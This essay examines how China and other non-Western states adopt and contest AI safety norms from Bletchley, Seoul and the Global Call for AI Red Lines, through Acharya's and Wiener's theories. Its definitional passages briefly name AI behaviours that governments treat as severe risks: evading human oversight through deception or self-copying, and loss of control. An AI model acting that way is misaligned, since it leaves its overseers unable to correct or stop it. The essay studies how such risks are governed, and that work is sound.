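# How China and other non-Western states adapt and contest AI safety norms

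## The AI safety norms that are spreading

AI safety norms are shared expectations about what AI developers, and the governments that oversee them, should do to prevent the technology from causing serious harm. The best-known group of these norms concerns the most capable models. Officials, companies and scientists wrote these norms down between November 2023 and September 2025, at summits in Britain and South Korea and in an open letter launched at the United Nations. Western governments, laboratories and campaign groups organized most of this work, but China, India, Brazil, the Gulf states and several African countries signed parts of it. As the norms spread, such states restate them to suit their own priorities, above all sovereignty, development and state security.

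### The basic terms

Scholars of international relations define a norm as a shared expectation about how actors of a given kind ought to behave. It need not be a law. No treaty obliges the United States or China to keep AI out of the decision to launch a nuclear weapon, but their heads of state agreed in 2024 that humans should make that decision, as the organisers of the Global Call for AI Red Lines, an open letter, point out. Each side now has grounds to object if the other backs away from the agreement.

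Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The governments that met at Bletchley Park in 2023 defined it as models that match or exceed "the capabilities present in today's most advanced models", along with narrower systems that could cause comparable harm. The companies that made pledges at Seoul six months later included only the general-purpose models. Under both definitions, a model at the frontier this year falls behind it next year as more capable models appear, and a developer some months behind the leaders can argue that the wording exempts it from the duties.

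A red line is a use or behaviour of AI that all parties agree to prohibit outright. It differs from a threshold, which is a level of risk at which a developer must take steps, such as adding safeguards, before continuing. People in the field blur the two. When companies at Seoul agreed to set thresholds, Beth Barnes, founder of the model-testing organisation METR, welcomed them as "red lines", although the companies had promised only to stay below a level of risk they would define themselves.

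Loss of control is the least settled of these terms. Roughly, it means an AI system acting outside human direction in a way people cannot readily stop. Researchers interviewed in *Q&A* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, apply it to models that stray so far from their authorized limits that an operator can no longer prevent or contain the result. ASIS International, a security professionals' association, reports that the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by a large international panel, adds that regaining control may be very expensive or impossible. Apollo Research, a group that studies dangerous behaviour in models, compared existing definitions and found that some cover failures already happening in current systems, while others cover only highly advanced or even superintelligent AI. It proposed three grades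 instead: deviation, bounded loss of control and strict loss of control. Two governments that warn of "loss of control" may therefore be worried about quite different events.

### Four claims

It is common to speak of AI safety as one thing, which a country is either for or against. The package comes apart into four claims, though, and a government can take one and leave the rest:

1. Frontier models may cause catastrophe.
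2. Developers must test them for dangerous capabilities before release.
3. Developers must hold a model back, or stop building it, if its risks pass a threshold and no safeguard brings them down again.
4. Some uses and behaviours of AI must be banned worldwide.

The warning about catastrophe is a factual claim rather than a norm. It is the reason for the other three, but a state could accept it without accepting any duty to act. Testing and stopping are duties for companies. A worldwide ban is a duty for states and is much harder to achieve, because a firm can test its model on its own, while a ban requires rivals to agree and to be able to check on each other. The signatures follow this order of difficulty. Governments signed the warning, companies signed the promise to stop, and private citizens and organisations signed the demand for a ban.

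### Bletchley: the warning

The British government convened the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which the UK government published. They recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most capable models. They named cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of special concern. Alongside deliberate misuse, they listed "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", a diplomatic way of describing loss of control over AI.

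The governments went less far on testing. Their declaration says developers of unusually powerful systems have "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including through testing and evaluation. The governments only "encourage" developers to be open about how they plan to measure and reduce dangerous capabilities. The declaration doesn't require developers to submit models to anyone, and it contains no duty to stop and no ban.

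The signatories also allowed for differences based on "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks", both in how a country classifies risks and in its frontier safety policies generally. They welcomed "development-orientated approaches" and spoke of bridging the digital divide. These clauses probably helped bring in a wide range of governments. Because of them, a state that later adapts the norm to its own conditions can correctly say that the founding text permits it.

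China signed, as did Brazil, Chile, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, Türkiye, the United Arab Emirates, Japan and South Korea. Non-Western states make up about half the countries on the list, depending on whether Latin America is counted as Western. Russia and South Africa are not on it. The list records the countries represented at the meeting, so a country's absence is weak evidence that its government rejected the ideas.

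### Seoul: the promise to stop

The follow-up summit, which Britain and South Korea hosted on 21 and 22 May 2024, produced the most demanding text of the three, and its signatories were companies. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy in a database of AI governance documents, records the companies' promises to assess the risks of a frontier model before deploying it and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They agree to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" unless adequately mitigated, and to give specific examples. They also agree to explain how they will keep the model below those thresholds and what they will do if it reaches them. If no safeguard suffices, they promise "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". Each company also undertook to publish a safety framework describing how it would do all this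 for its own models before the next summit, in France in February 2025.

The commitments are voluntary, and each company chooses its own thresholds. Under the commitments, companies should set these with input from "trusted actors", including their home governments, and the thresholds should align with international agreements those governments have joined. A signatory in San Francisco and one in Beijing might therefore stop at different points and both comply.

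The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists sixteen initial signatories. Eleven were North American or European. The others were Zhipu.ai from China, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea. MLex (2025) reported that the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.ai joined in February 2025, along with the American firms Nvidia and Magic. Three of the twenty signatories were then Chinese.

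Some companies that signed AI safety commitments at Seoul have not fulfilled them. AI Frontiers' 2025 commentary *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* described compliance around the world as patchy and found that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the commitments. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found twelve published frameworks, mostly from American firms. Publication did not divide neatly between Western and non-Western companies, since Naver and G42 had each written a framework, while IBM and the French developer Mistral had signed at Seoul but were not on METR's list.

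Governments signed two further texts at Seoul, but China signed neither. *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024, Australian government copy) was a leaders' statement issued by ten states and the European Union. Japan, South Korea and Singapore were the only signatories from outside the West. The next day, ministers from 27 states and the EU agreed to work out shared risk thresholds for frontier models. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* (2024) lists two capabilities that these ministers thought could pose severe risks: meaningfully helping non-state actors seeking chemical or biological weapons, and evading human oversight, for instance through deception or self-copying. India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates all signed this second text, but Brazil did not. China sent a delegation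 that took part in the discussions, and the UK announcement gives no reason why it did not sign.

| State | Bletchley Declaration (2023) | Seoul Declaration, leaders (2024) | Seoul Ministerial Statement (2024) | Companies in the Seoul commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | yes | no | no | Zhipu.ai; MiniMax and 01.ai from 2025 |
| Brazil | yes | no | no | none |
| United Arab Emirates | yes | no | yes | G42, Technology Innovation Institute |
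| South Korea | yes | yes | yes | Naver, Samsung Electronics |
| Japan, Singapore | yes | yes | yes | none |
| Chile, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, Philippines, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye | yes | no | yes | none |
| Mexico | no | no | yes | none |
| Russia, South Africa | no | no | no | none |

### The Global Call: the demand for a ban

On 22 September 2025 the Nobel Peace Prize laureate Maria Ressa announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the UN General Assembly in New York. It launched with the support of more than 200 prominent people and 70 organisations, according to its organisers (*Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement*, 2025), and now lists over 300 people and 90 organisations. Its supporters ask governments to reach an international agreement on red lines, with "robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026.

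The organisers give examples of possible red lines but endorse none of them, on the ground that scientists and diplomats will have to settle the definitions. Some examples concern how people use AI, such as giving it the authority to launch nuclear weapons, letting it kill without meaningful human control, or using it for social scoring and mass surveillance. Others concern what AI systems do themselves, such as copying or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization. Another example, the "termination principle", would forbid building any system that people cannot shut down immediately if they lose control of it.

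The organisers call red lines "the lowest common denominator on which states can agree". That seems right for nuclear launch but is harder to believe for mass surveillance. They note that all 193 member states of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, adopted a recommendation against mass surveillance in 2021. But such recommendations are not binding, and governments can endorse one while disagreeing about which of their own practices count as mass surveillance.

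The Call is addressed to states, so none is a party to it. Its Chinese signatories are prominent, however, and include Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour; Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the search company Baidu; Zeng Yi, who heads the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance; and Xue Lan, a Tsinghua University dean whom AI Frontiers describes as a key adviser to China's cabinet, the State Council. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and Z.ai, the company that signed at Seoul as Zhipu, signed as organisations. Other signatories include former presidents of Colombia and Peru, the Nigerian digital rights group Paradigm Initiative, and the Indian Society of Artificial Intelligence and Law.

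The deadline is weeks away and there is still no agreement. On 24 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres was still asking countries to develop a global framework within a year, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026).

### How Western is the package?

The case for calling these norms Western rests mostly on who organised the efforts to establish them. Britain convened the Bletchley summit and co-hosted the one in Seoul. Of the Call's three organisers, one is the French Center for AI Safety, another is a centre at the University of California, Berkeley, and the third, The Future Society, regularly advises American and European policymakers. The promise to stop at a threshold generalised what some American laboratories were already doing. OpenAI's head of global affairs welcomed the Seoul commitments as a way to spread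 practices like the framework her company had adopted the year before. Even the shared scientific survey, Bengio, Clare and colleagues' *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), carries a British ministry's publication number.

The label fits less well given who argued for the content. Yao, Zhang and Zeng contributed to that report, alongside scientists from India, Brazil, Kenya and elsewhere. Two months before the Seoul summit, which South Korea helped to host, Chinese and Western scientists had jointly called for red lines in a *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence (IDAIS)* (2024). The organisers of the Global Call took their example about self-replicating systems partly from that statement. Seventeen Chinese companies have since made a domestic pledge that strongly resembles the Seoul text, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) observed. The people in China who argue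 for these norms helped to write them, though this does not mean that the Chinese government did.

Western governments do not support the package as a bloc either. In September 2026, leaders from 21 countries and the European Commission issued *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the President of Finland published. They asked for Bletchley's pre-release testing to be made mandatory and raised the possibility of a new international body to verify compliance. Singapore signed. As of 22 September, China and India had not, and neither had the United States, France, Japan or Britain, which had hosted Bletchley (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*).

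Counting signatures is not enough to tell whether AI safety norms have spread, and other countries' versions should not be treated as faulty copies of a finished Western original. A government might sign the Bletchley Declaration and then require tests before AI systems are released, but use those tests mainly to look for content that threatens the state. It would have kept the language and the procedure but changed the danger they guard against. Observers may disagree about whether the norm has spread to a new country, become a different norm, or survived only as vocabulary.

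## Acharya's theory of localization

In *How Ideas Spread* (2004), the political scientist Amitav Acharya asked why Southeast Asian governments accepted one foreign idea about security in the 1990s and rejected another. He argued that local actors rebuild a foreign norm until it fits their existing beliefs and practices, a process he called localization. A norm's chances of acceptance, in his view, depend on how much room it leaves for such rebuilding.

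### The two pictures he rejected

In the 1990s, many scholars of norms studied campaigns that most of their readers would support, such as those against land mines, chemical weapons and racism. In their accounts, activists from abroad teach a universal norm and local beliefs obstruct it. Acharya called this outlook "moral cosmopolitanism" and objected that it makes all resistance look illegitimate and treats local people only as learners. He granted that it describes some cases well. But many norms combine moral principles with concerns about efficiency, and recipients can be more selective about those. The duty to test AI models seems to be one of these mixed norms.

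Other scholars had looked more closely at conditions inside each country. Jeffrey Checkel, for example, argued that a norm spreads faster where it has a "cultural match" with a country's laws, public debate and bureaucracy. Acharya thought this too static because it treats a match as something that either exists or doesn't. The idea can explain why a norm fails, but not how people come to accept one that fitted badly at first, which is the process he wanted to study.

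Acharya took his model from historians of early Southeast Asia. The Dutch historian Jacob van Leur argued that local rulers sought out Indian ideas because the Hindu notion of a universal sovereign raised their standing. Earlier accounts had said that conquerors or traders brought these ideas to the region. The rulers kept their older belief in a king's innate spiritual energy, and Thai shrines similarly placed Buddhist deities alongside local spirits. Later historians thought van Leur had exaggerated local initiative, and critics have made a similar complaint about research on localization.

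### How local actors rebuild a norm

People judge a foreign norm against their cognitive prior, which Acharya defined as "an existing set of ideas, belief systems, and norms" in *Whose Ideas Matter?* (2009), a book that grew partly out of the article. The prior need not be ancient or local in origin, and a principle that a state now defends as its own tradition may have been adopted from abroad. Ellen Frost's 2009 review of the book highlights its history of non-intervention, the rule that states keep out of each other's internal affairs. The rule came from the European state system. Asian leaders did not emphasize it just after the Second World War, and it gained its standing in Asia only at the Bandung Conference, a 1955 meeting of Asian and African governments.

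An insider proponent is a trusted local person or body that argues for a foreign norm in local terms. It may be an official, a think tank or a campaign group, but its audience must see it as upholding local values. Acharya's example is a group of Soviet defence specialists who favoured "non-provocative defence", meaning forces that can repel an attack but are poorly suited to launching one. They revived a defensive tradition in Soviet history, partly so critics would not think they were borrowing from the West.

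Grafting attaches the new norm to an older one that forbids or requires something similar. Campaigners against chemical weapons, for example, drew on the older norm against poison. Pruning removes the parts of the new norm that do not fit. Acharya says pruning must not compromise the norm's "core attributes".

Governments may look for new norms after a crisis, a shift in the balance of power or a change of regime, or because a norm has caught on elsewhere. Whether they localize a new norm or let it replace an old one depends largely on how strong the old one is. The campaign against foot-binding in China succeeded because Chinese reformers already wanted to raise the status of women. A campaign against female circumcision in Kenya in the 1930s failed because nationalists there regarded the practice as part of their identity. Localization is most likely between these extremes, when people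 think their institutions are sound but inadequate to a new problem. It is also more likely among people with a strong sense of being unique, who rarely adopt anything foreign unchanged.

Acharya divides the process into four stages, each with a condition for progress:

| Stage | What local actors do | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Prelocalization | Resist the norm, doubting its use and fearing for their own institutions | Parts of the existing order remain strong, though others have lost credit or cannot cope with new problems |
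| Local initiative | Borrow the norm and present it as valuable to a local audience | Willing and credible insider proponents |
| Adaptation | Graft and prune the norm, and adjust some local practices in turn | An existing norm to graft it on to, so that the import adds to the local order |
| Amplification | Build new instruments from the mixture, with the local element still plain to see | A chance for local norms to win recognition abroad |

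In Acharya's view, localization has happened when an existing institution responds to a foreign idea by taking on new tasks or members and creating new policy tools, while keeping its original goals. Some older norms may change considerably, but their overall ranking stays the same. Acharya allows that people may, over a long period, grow used to the foreign norm and let it displace the local one, but he does not treat this as the normal outcome.

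### Two proposals to ASEAN

Between 1986 and 1990, Soviet, Canadian and Australian leaders proposed a new security institution for the Asia-Pacific. They drew on "common security", a European idea that rivals should rely on shared institutions and mutual reassurance instead of deterrence. They modeled the institution on the Conference on Security and Cooperation in Europe, whose members accepted binding obligations and intrusive inspections, and treated human rights as part of security.

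The proposals clashed with the habits of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), the regional organisation that Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Singapore and Thailand had founded in 1967. Its members avoided military cooperation within ASEAN and preferred informal agreements. They had also declared a Zone of Peace, Freedom and Neutrality (ZOPFAN) to limit the role of outside powers. Ali Alatas, a former Indonesian foreign minister, later told Acharya, "You cannot just take European institutions and plant them in Asia".

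In exchanges with Western scholars, a network of regional think tanks called ASEAN-ISIS recast common security as "cooperative security", which ASEAN's members could accept. The new version still included all the powers and rejected deterrence, but it dropped the legal obligations and the link to domestic politics. It was easy to graft onto ASEAN's existing norms because ASEAN already refused to act as a military alliance and Indonesia had long promoted a shared doctrine of "regional resilience". This led to the ASEAN Regional Forum, which first met in 1994 with the United States, China, Japan and Russia among its members. The Forum had no secretariat and no inspections, and its foreign ministers met only in ASEAN countries. The new approach replaced ZOPFAN, but non-interference remained ASEAN's most important norm.

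The second proposal followed the 1997 Asian financial crisis. Thailand's new foreign minister, Surin Pitsuwan, argued that ASEAN members should be free to comment openly on a neighbour's domestic affairs when these affected the region. His "flexible engagement" owed much to the norm of humanitarian intervention and the promotion of human rights, though he had pruned it heavily and left out any mention of coercion or sanctions. Singapore's foreign minister, S. Jayakumar, said that abandoning non-interference would be "the surest and quickest way to ruin" ASEAN. Pitsuwan dropped the term in July 1998. ASEAN created an informal peer review of its members' economies and a ministerial "troika" for crises, but it told the troika to stay out of internal affairs.

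Acharya gives four reasons why cooperative security fared better in ASEAN than flexible engagement. ZOPFAN had already lost credibility within ASEAN, while members still believed that non-interference had kept the peace among them. A regional network promoted cooperative security, whereas flexible engagement's only backers within ASEAN were Pitsuwan and Malaysia's Anwar Ibrahim, whom their peers regarded as agents of the West. Flexible engagement, unlike cooperative security, had no older norms to build on. Finally, cooperative security promised ASEAN a larger role in Asia, while members feared that flexible engagement would provoke China and undermine the new Forum.

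All four differences favour the same proposal, so the comparison cannot show which mattered most. It is evidence against the view that power alone explains the outcome, because the United States at first opposed the kind of institution that succeeded, and flexible engagement was closer to the diplomacy that Washington and the European Union preferred.

Domestic politics is a rival explanation that is harder to dismiss. Authoritarian governments had an obvious reason to reject outside comment on their affairs, while cooperative security did not threaten them. Acharya replies that non-interference already served largely to protect such governments, so their interests were part of ASEAN's cognitive prior. He adds that Thailand and the Philippines stayed loyal to the consensus against their own preference. The second reply is better evidence that a norm influenced behavior, because those two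 governments gave up something they wanted. But if, as the first reply implies, the prior includes rulers' interest in staying in power, then proof that officials reshaped a norm to fit the prior cannot show whether they acted from belief or self-interest.

### Norm subsidiarity

Localization brings in a foreign norm for use at home. Acharya's *Norm Subsidiarity and Regional Orders* (2011) describes an outward-facing process, norm subsidiarity, in which local actors create rules to protect their autonomy from "dominance, neglect, violation, or abuse by more powerful central actors". They may write new rules, or reaffirm a global rule that they think the great powers have ignored. Acharya examines how Asian and African leaders resisted Cold War alliances, especially the American-backed Southeast Asia Treaty Organization. At Bandung they used non-intervention and the equality of states, principles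 of European origin, to limit what the great powers could ask of them.

A government localizes a norm because it sees some use in it, but turns to subsidiarity because it distrusts the states that make the rules. It can do both at once. For example, China could borrow a testing rule for its own developers and still back the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), a possible case of subsidiarity that began work in Shanghai in July 2026.

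### Criticisms

One worry is that no evidence could count against the theory. If adoption with changes counts as localization, and even full adoption may be its late stage, almost any outcome seems to fit. Acharya does count flexible engagement as a failure, which partly answers the worry. A study by the political scientist David Capie (2012) gives a better answer. It examined how Southeast Asia responded to the Responsibility to Protect, the norm that states must protect populations from mass atrocities. Capie disputed some scholars' view that the norm had been localized there. Governments in the region sometimes used its language, but outsiders did most of the advocacy, no well-connected insider took up the cause, and no regional institution absorbed it. Governments accepted the parts they found least threatening and quietly resisted the rest.

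A case can therefore fail to count as localization under Acharya's demanding definition. Zimmermann's *Global Norms with a Local Face* uses "localization" more broadly, for any result of interpreting a norm in a new context that is neither rejection nor full adoption. The selective acceptance Capie found might well qualify by that standard.

Another criticism is that the theory treats governments as representatives of local people. Zimmermann, Deitelhoff and Lesch (2017), in *Unlocking the Agency of the Governed*, complain that scholars of resistance to global norms attribute local agency to a surprisingly wide group, including governments. They also note that regional organisations often use localization to ward off outside interference. Acharya's own cases show the problem. The Southeast Asian campaign groups that wanted a tougher line on Burma's military rulers were as local as the region's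 governments, but his account presents them mainly as carriers of a foreign norm, backed by Western donors.

Explaining how a norm won acceptance does not mean approving of the people who reshaped it, and Acharya says openly that non-interference protected authoritarian rule. But he also calls localization "progressive", and Zimmermann observes that scholars in this tradition often present it as the desirable result. It is safer to use the theory to describe localization without praising it.

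The third difficulty matters most for China. Acharya based the theory on a group of small and medium-sized states that received ideas from stronger ones. A great power is under less pressure to accept a foreign norm, and its local version may become a foreign norm that other states have to deal with. Zimmermann and colleagues argue that research on localization neglects how local versions change the global norm. They point to Brazil and other states whose stance on AIDS drugs changed how governments everywhere interpret patent rules. *Circular Dynamics of International Norms and Institutions* (2025) extends the theory to cover how localized versions spread to other countries and into international rules.

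In Acharya's defence, his mechanism does not depend on the state being weak, since the Soviet specialists were insiders in a superpower. His amplification stage also allows for local norms gaining recognition abroad, but it does not cover a state with the means to press its version on others.

### Signs to look for in an AI text

Applied to AI, the theory suggests several things to check in a law, a standard or a diplomatic statement, and in the record of how it came about:

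- The foreign norm came first. If a ministry was already screening chatbots for banned content before November 2023, that screening cannot have begun as a local version of Bletchley's testing.
- The drafters kept part of the foreign norm and cut part of it. A text might repeat the warning about catastrophe and the call for tests, for instance, but drop the duty to stop.
- They tied the new duty to an older domestic law, doctrine or slogan that asks for something similar.
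- Scientists or officials with standing at home argued for it in local terms.
- An existing agency gained a new task or tool, such as a licence, a test or a reporting duty.
- The older order of priorities survived, which shows most clearly where safety conflicts with growth or state security.
- The government now offers its version to other countries as a model.

No single sign is conclusive, but the fifth deserves the most weight because it is the hardest to fake by borrowing vocabulary. A text with foreign vocabulary but no new instrument looks more like the selective acceptance Capie described. The type of objection a government raises is also evidence. A government can dispute when or to whom a duty applies (applicatory contestation) and still localize it, while denying the duty altogether (validity contestation) is closer to rejection.

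How much local actors reshape a norm depends partly on how precisely it is worded. Zimmermann compared three sets of rule-of-law norms in Guatemala, on children's rights, access to public information and international commissions, and found that local actors reshaped the more precise norms less. AI safety norms are mostly vague. The Seoul commitments, for example, let companies choose their own risk thresholds. Heavy reshaping is therefore to be expected.

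Acharya's limit on pruning is also hard to apply to vague norms, because he gives no rule for identifying a norm's core. A government that turns Bletchley's safety tests into checks on political content has localized the norm if its core is testing before release, but not if its core is testing for catastrophic capabilities.

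## Wiener's theory of contestation and when disputes weaken a norm

Acharya studied how a region reshapes a norm that comes from outside. Antje Wiener, a political scientist at the University of Hamburg, studies how objections affect the norm itself. She uses "contestation" to mean objecting to a norm or arguing over what it means or how it applies, and she argues that it can make a norm more legitimate. Other scholars have since tried to work out when it does so and when it weakens the norm.

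### How argument can strengthen a norm

Wiener (2020) argues in *The Concept of Norm Contestation* that people adjust their behaviour to a norm but also change its meaning whenever they apply it, argue about it or break it. She calls this the "dual quality" of norms. She objects that much research in the 1990s covered only the first half, since it took international norms as given and asked how to get states to comply with them.

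Wiener therefore thinks that wide compliance cannot show that a norm is good. She even says that "only a contested norm can ever be a good norm". In her view, a norm is legitimate only if the people living under it share its values and accept how it is carried out, and they come to do so by challenging it and hearing the answers. Her argument rests on an old legal maxim that what affects everyone must have everyone's approval, though she admits that world politics will never meet this standard.

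Wiener (2017), in *A Theory of Contestation*, a summary of her 2014 book of the same name, distinguishes between reactive and proactive contestation. A government contests a norm reactively when it rejects the norm or refuses to implement it, for example by staying away from an AI summit because it dislikes the draft text. It contests proactively when it engages with the norm critically, to clarify what it means or to agree on how to put it into practice, for example by attending the summit and arguing for a different definition of a frontier model.

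Wiener is most hopeful about proactive contestation, but only where people have regular access to it and meet often enough to understand each other. Her model is climate policy, where years of negotiation produced the principle of "common but differentiated responsibility", under which all states must act but some must do more than others.

### Three levels of norm

That principle sits at the middle of three levels that Wiener distinguishes. Fundamental norms are broad and carry great moral weight, but they don't tell anyone exactly what to do. Standards and regulations give instructions that a firm or a person can follow without further interpretation. Organizing principles connect the two, and they usually grow out of political practice. Her fisheries example shows the levels most clearly, and AI safety norms fit the same scheme:

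| Level | In fisheries | In AI safety | Dispute Wiener expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fundamental norm | Fishing should be sustainable | Humans should stay in control of AI | Most |
| Organizing principle | Precaution when the effects of fishing are uncertain | Developers hold back a model whose risks pass a threshold | Some |
| Standard or regulation | A catch quota or a minimum mesh size for nets | Companies that signed at Seoul publish a safety framework by February 2025 | Least |

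Hardly anyone opposes sustainability or human control of AI, yet the broadest norms attract the most dispute because they need many further measures before they have any effect, and people can object to each measure. A standard leaves less to argue about. It is also easier to ignore, as people do when they overfish or cross the road against the lights. The Seoul deadline fits this pattern, since several companies missed it without disputing what it meant.

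### Who gets to object

Wiener also asks who is in a position to judge a norm, and she describes three ways of doing so, which she calls practices of validation:

- **Formal validation** is the negotiation of treaties and other official documents. Only people with official authority can take part.
- **Social recognition** develops in a group whose members have dealt with each other for so long that they take certain norms for granted. Newcomers lack it.
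- **Cultural validation** is the judgement that each person makes from their own background and experience. Everyone has access to it.

A diplomat negotiating a fisheries treaty may be able to use all three, while someone who fishes for a living is given the finished quota and can only follow it or oppose it. In *Agency of the governed in global international relations*, Wiener (2017) similarly distinguishes people who have only "the option to reject" from those who can also change what a norm means. She expects objections to increase as access falls. For instance, an official at the Seoul summit could argue over the wording of a text on AI risk, but a software developer in Lagos or Jakarta who later has to follow a rule based on that text could not.

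### Disputing a norm's validity or its application

Wiener argues that some argument over a norm strengthens it and that there can be too much, but gives no clear limit. Scholars of norm decay had taken the opposite view, that any public challenge weakens a norm. In *Things We Lost in the Fire*, Deitelhoff and Zimmermann (2013) responded to both views by arguing that the effect depends on what the objection is about.

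In applicatory contestation, people accept a norm but dispute when, how or to whom it applies. Such disputes are normal, because nobody who drafts a rule can foresee every case, and settling them usually makes the rule clearer. In validity contestation (which Deitelhoff and Zimmermann at first called "justificatory"), people deny that the norm is right or binding at all. Zimmermann and colleagues wrote in 2017 that most campaigners in the long dispute over patents on AIDS drugs accepted patents on medicines and asked for wider exemptions during a health crisis, which is applicatory contestation. If they had argued that patent rules should not cover medicines, they would have been contesting the norm's validity.

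Deitelhoff and Zimmermann consider a norm stable if most of those it addresses comply with it and still describe violations as violations. One government's breach may even strengthen the norm if that government claims a special exception or others condemn the breach. The norm erodes when breaches become common and nobody calls them breaches any more. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann think this is most likely when objections shift from how the norm applies to whether it is valid, and when they never stop, so that no interpretation has time to settle.

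They also expect more disputes over application when a norm is vague and when it requires action rather than restraint. A general duty to test AI models is vague and requires action, so it should cause more of these disputes than a precisely worded ban. Frequent argument over how to test is therefore weak evidence that states are turning against testing.

### The evidence from six disputes

A decade later, Zimmermann, Deitelhoff and three colleagues tested the idea in *International Norm Disputes* (2023). They examined four contemporary norms: the prohibition of torture, the responsibility to protect populations from atrocities, the moratorium on commercial whaling, and the duty to prosecute international crimes, which the International Criminal Court (ICC) embodies. They added two historical cases, privateering (in which governments licensed private ships to attack enemy merchants) and the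 transatlantic slave trade.

Norms were likely to weaken when challengers contested the validity of their core claims. They stayed robust when challengers contested only their application, as long as the dispute did not become permanent. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann had already found in 2013 that objections to the whaling moratorium moved from its application to its validity, which increasingly undermined it. Debate about the responsibility to protect stayed mostly on when and how to act, which helped make the norm more specific.

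Six cases are too few to establish a general law. Validity contestation could also be a symptom of a norm's decline as well as a cause, because a government has less to fear from openly attacking a norm that it sees losing support. Zimmermann and colleagues pointed out in 2017 that attacking a norm's validity can provoke other states into defending the norm and leave it stronger.

The results also come mainly from established norms, several of them written into treaties, whereas most AI safety norms are voluntary and only a few years old. Because AI safety norms have less settled agreement behind them, validity contestation might damage them more than it did the norms in these cases. However, rejecting a norm does not count as abandoning it if the state never accepted it.

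### Why disputes escalate

In the contemporary cases, challengers moved from disputing how a norm applied to disputing its validity because they came to see the procedures of international institutions as unfair. In the historical cases, the challengers' relative power mattered instead.

Lesch, Zimmermann and Deitelhoff (2024), in *Contestation from within*, apply the fairness explanation to two of the cases. African governments began to object strongly to the ICC after it issued an arrest warrant for Sudan's sitting president, Omar al-Bashir, in 2009. The Court and the UN Security Council did not respond, and the objections grew more radical, spread across the continent and eventually threatened the wider system for prosecuting individuals. The United States contested the prohibition of torture during its "war on terror" in the early 2000s, but other states did not take up its arguments.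 Lesch and colleagues credit this partly to the UN's Committee against Torture, a less hierarchical body that kept channels for disagreement open.

The comparison is suggestive, but the two disputes differ in more than procedure. A large group of the ICC's own members objected to the Court, whereas a single superpower challenged the ban on torture. Other governments may have declined to follow that superpower for reasons that had little to do with the committee.

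No court or Security Council backs any AI safety norm, so a dispute quite like the African one cannot arise yet. But any country that had no part in drafting a text such as the Seoul leaders' declaration can still object to how it was made. If fairness matters as much for AI as it did in the contemporary cases, ignoring that objection could turn a dispute over details into a rejection of the norm.

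Lesch and colleagues also note that strong states may attack a norm's validity from the start, because they expect to change the norm and worry less about shaming or sanctions. This describes China and the United States better than it does Chile or Kenya.

### Objections to the theory

Critics doubt that contestation is as beneficial as its theorists suggest. Wolff and Zimmermann (2016), in *Between Banyans and battle scenes*, reviewed the work of four scholars, including Wiener and Acharya, and found that all of them treated contestation as desirable on its face. Each also assumed some limit to acceptable contestation without defining or defending it. They concentrated on objections that dialogue could resolve and paid little attention to people who reject a fundamental norm and do not want dialogue. Studying only constructive disputes can make contestation in general look constructive.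 Wiener does warn that contestation can turn into dangerous conflict, but she attributes this largely to a lack of institutions for handling disagreement. That explanation leaves little room for cases in which the parties fully understand each other and still disagree.

Wiener herself raises the problem of unequal access, but others think the field underestimates it. In *Authoritarian Powers and Norm Contestation in the Liberal International Order*, an article about China and Russia, Bettiza and Lewis complain that research on contestation tends to overlook power or treat it as external. The maxim about everyone's approval is also awkward for any government that invokes it abroad while restricting debate at home, because the government's objection may let more states shape a norm without giving its own citizens any say.

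The most practical difficulty is that governments can disguise their rejection of a norm as a question about how to apply it. Lesch and colleagues accept this and cite conservative American administrations that used the language of human rights to challenge women's reproductive rights. Sincere objections can also be hard to classify. In their 2017 article, the same three scholars treated the dispute over AIDS drugs as mainly applicatory, but in 2024 they gave it as an example of validity contestation. They may have had different campaigners in mind, but the distinction needs to be used carefully if its own proponents apply it differently to the same case.

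In *The Politics of International Norms*, Stimmer classifies disputes differently, separating the justification for a norm from the action it requires. If states agree on both, the dispute has clarified the norm, and if they agree on neither, they have reached an impasse. She calls agreement on only the justification norm recognition, and agreement on only the action norm neglect. Norm neglect is a useful category for AI because it fits two governments that both require tests before release but look for different dangers. Neither objects to testing, so the distinction between validity and application would not capture their disagreement. Stimmer also finds that agreement on the justification helps make an outcome stable, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on shared procedures.

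### A test for classing an objection

Four questions, drawn from this research, help to class a state's objection to an AI norm:

1. What exactly does the norm require, of whom, and at which of Wiener's three levels does it lie?
2. Does the government deny that anyone should have this duty, or does it dispute when, to whom or how the duty applies?
3. If everyone accepted the objection, what would the norm still require? The answer may be a hollow prohibition, meaning a ban defined so narrowly that it forbids almost nothing anyone plans to do. In that case the objection amounts to a rejection, whatever its wording.
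4. What does the government do once others have met its objection? It may accept the duty and call breaches of it breaches, or it may find a new objection.

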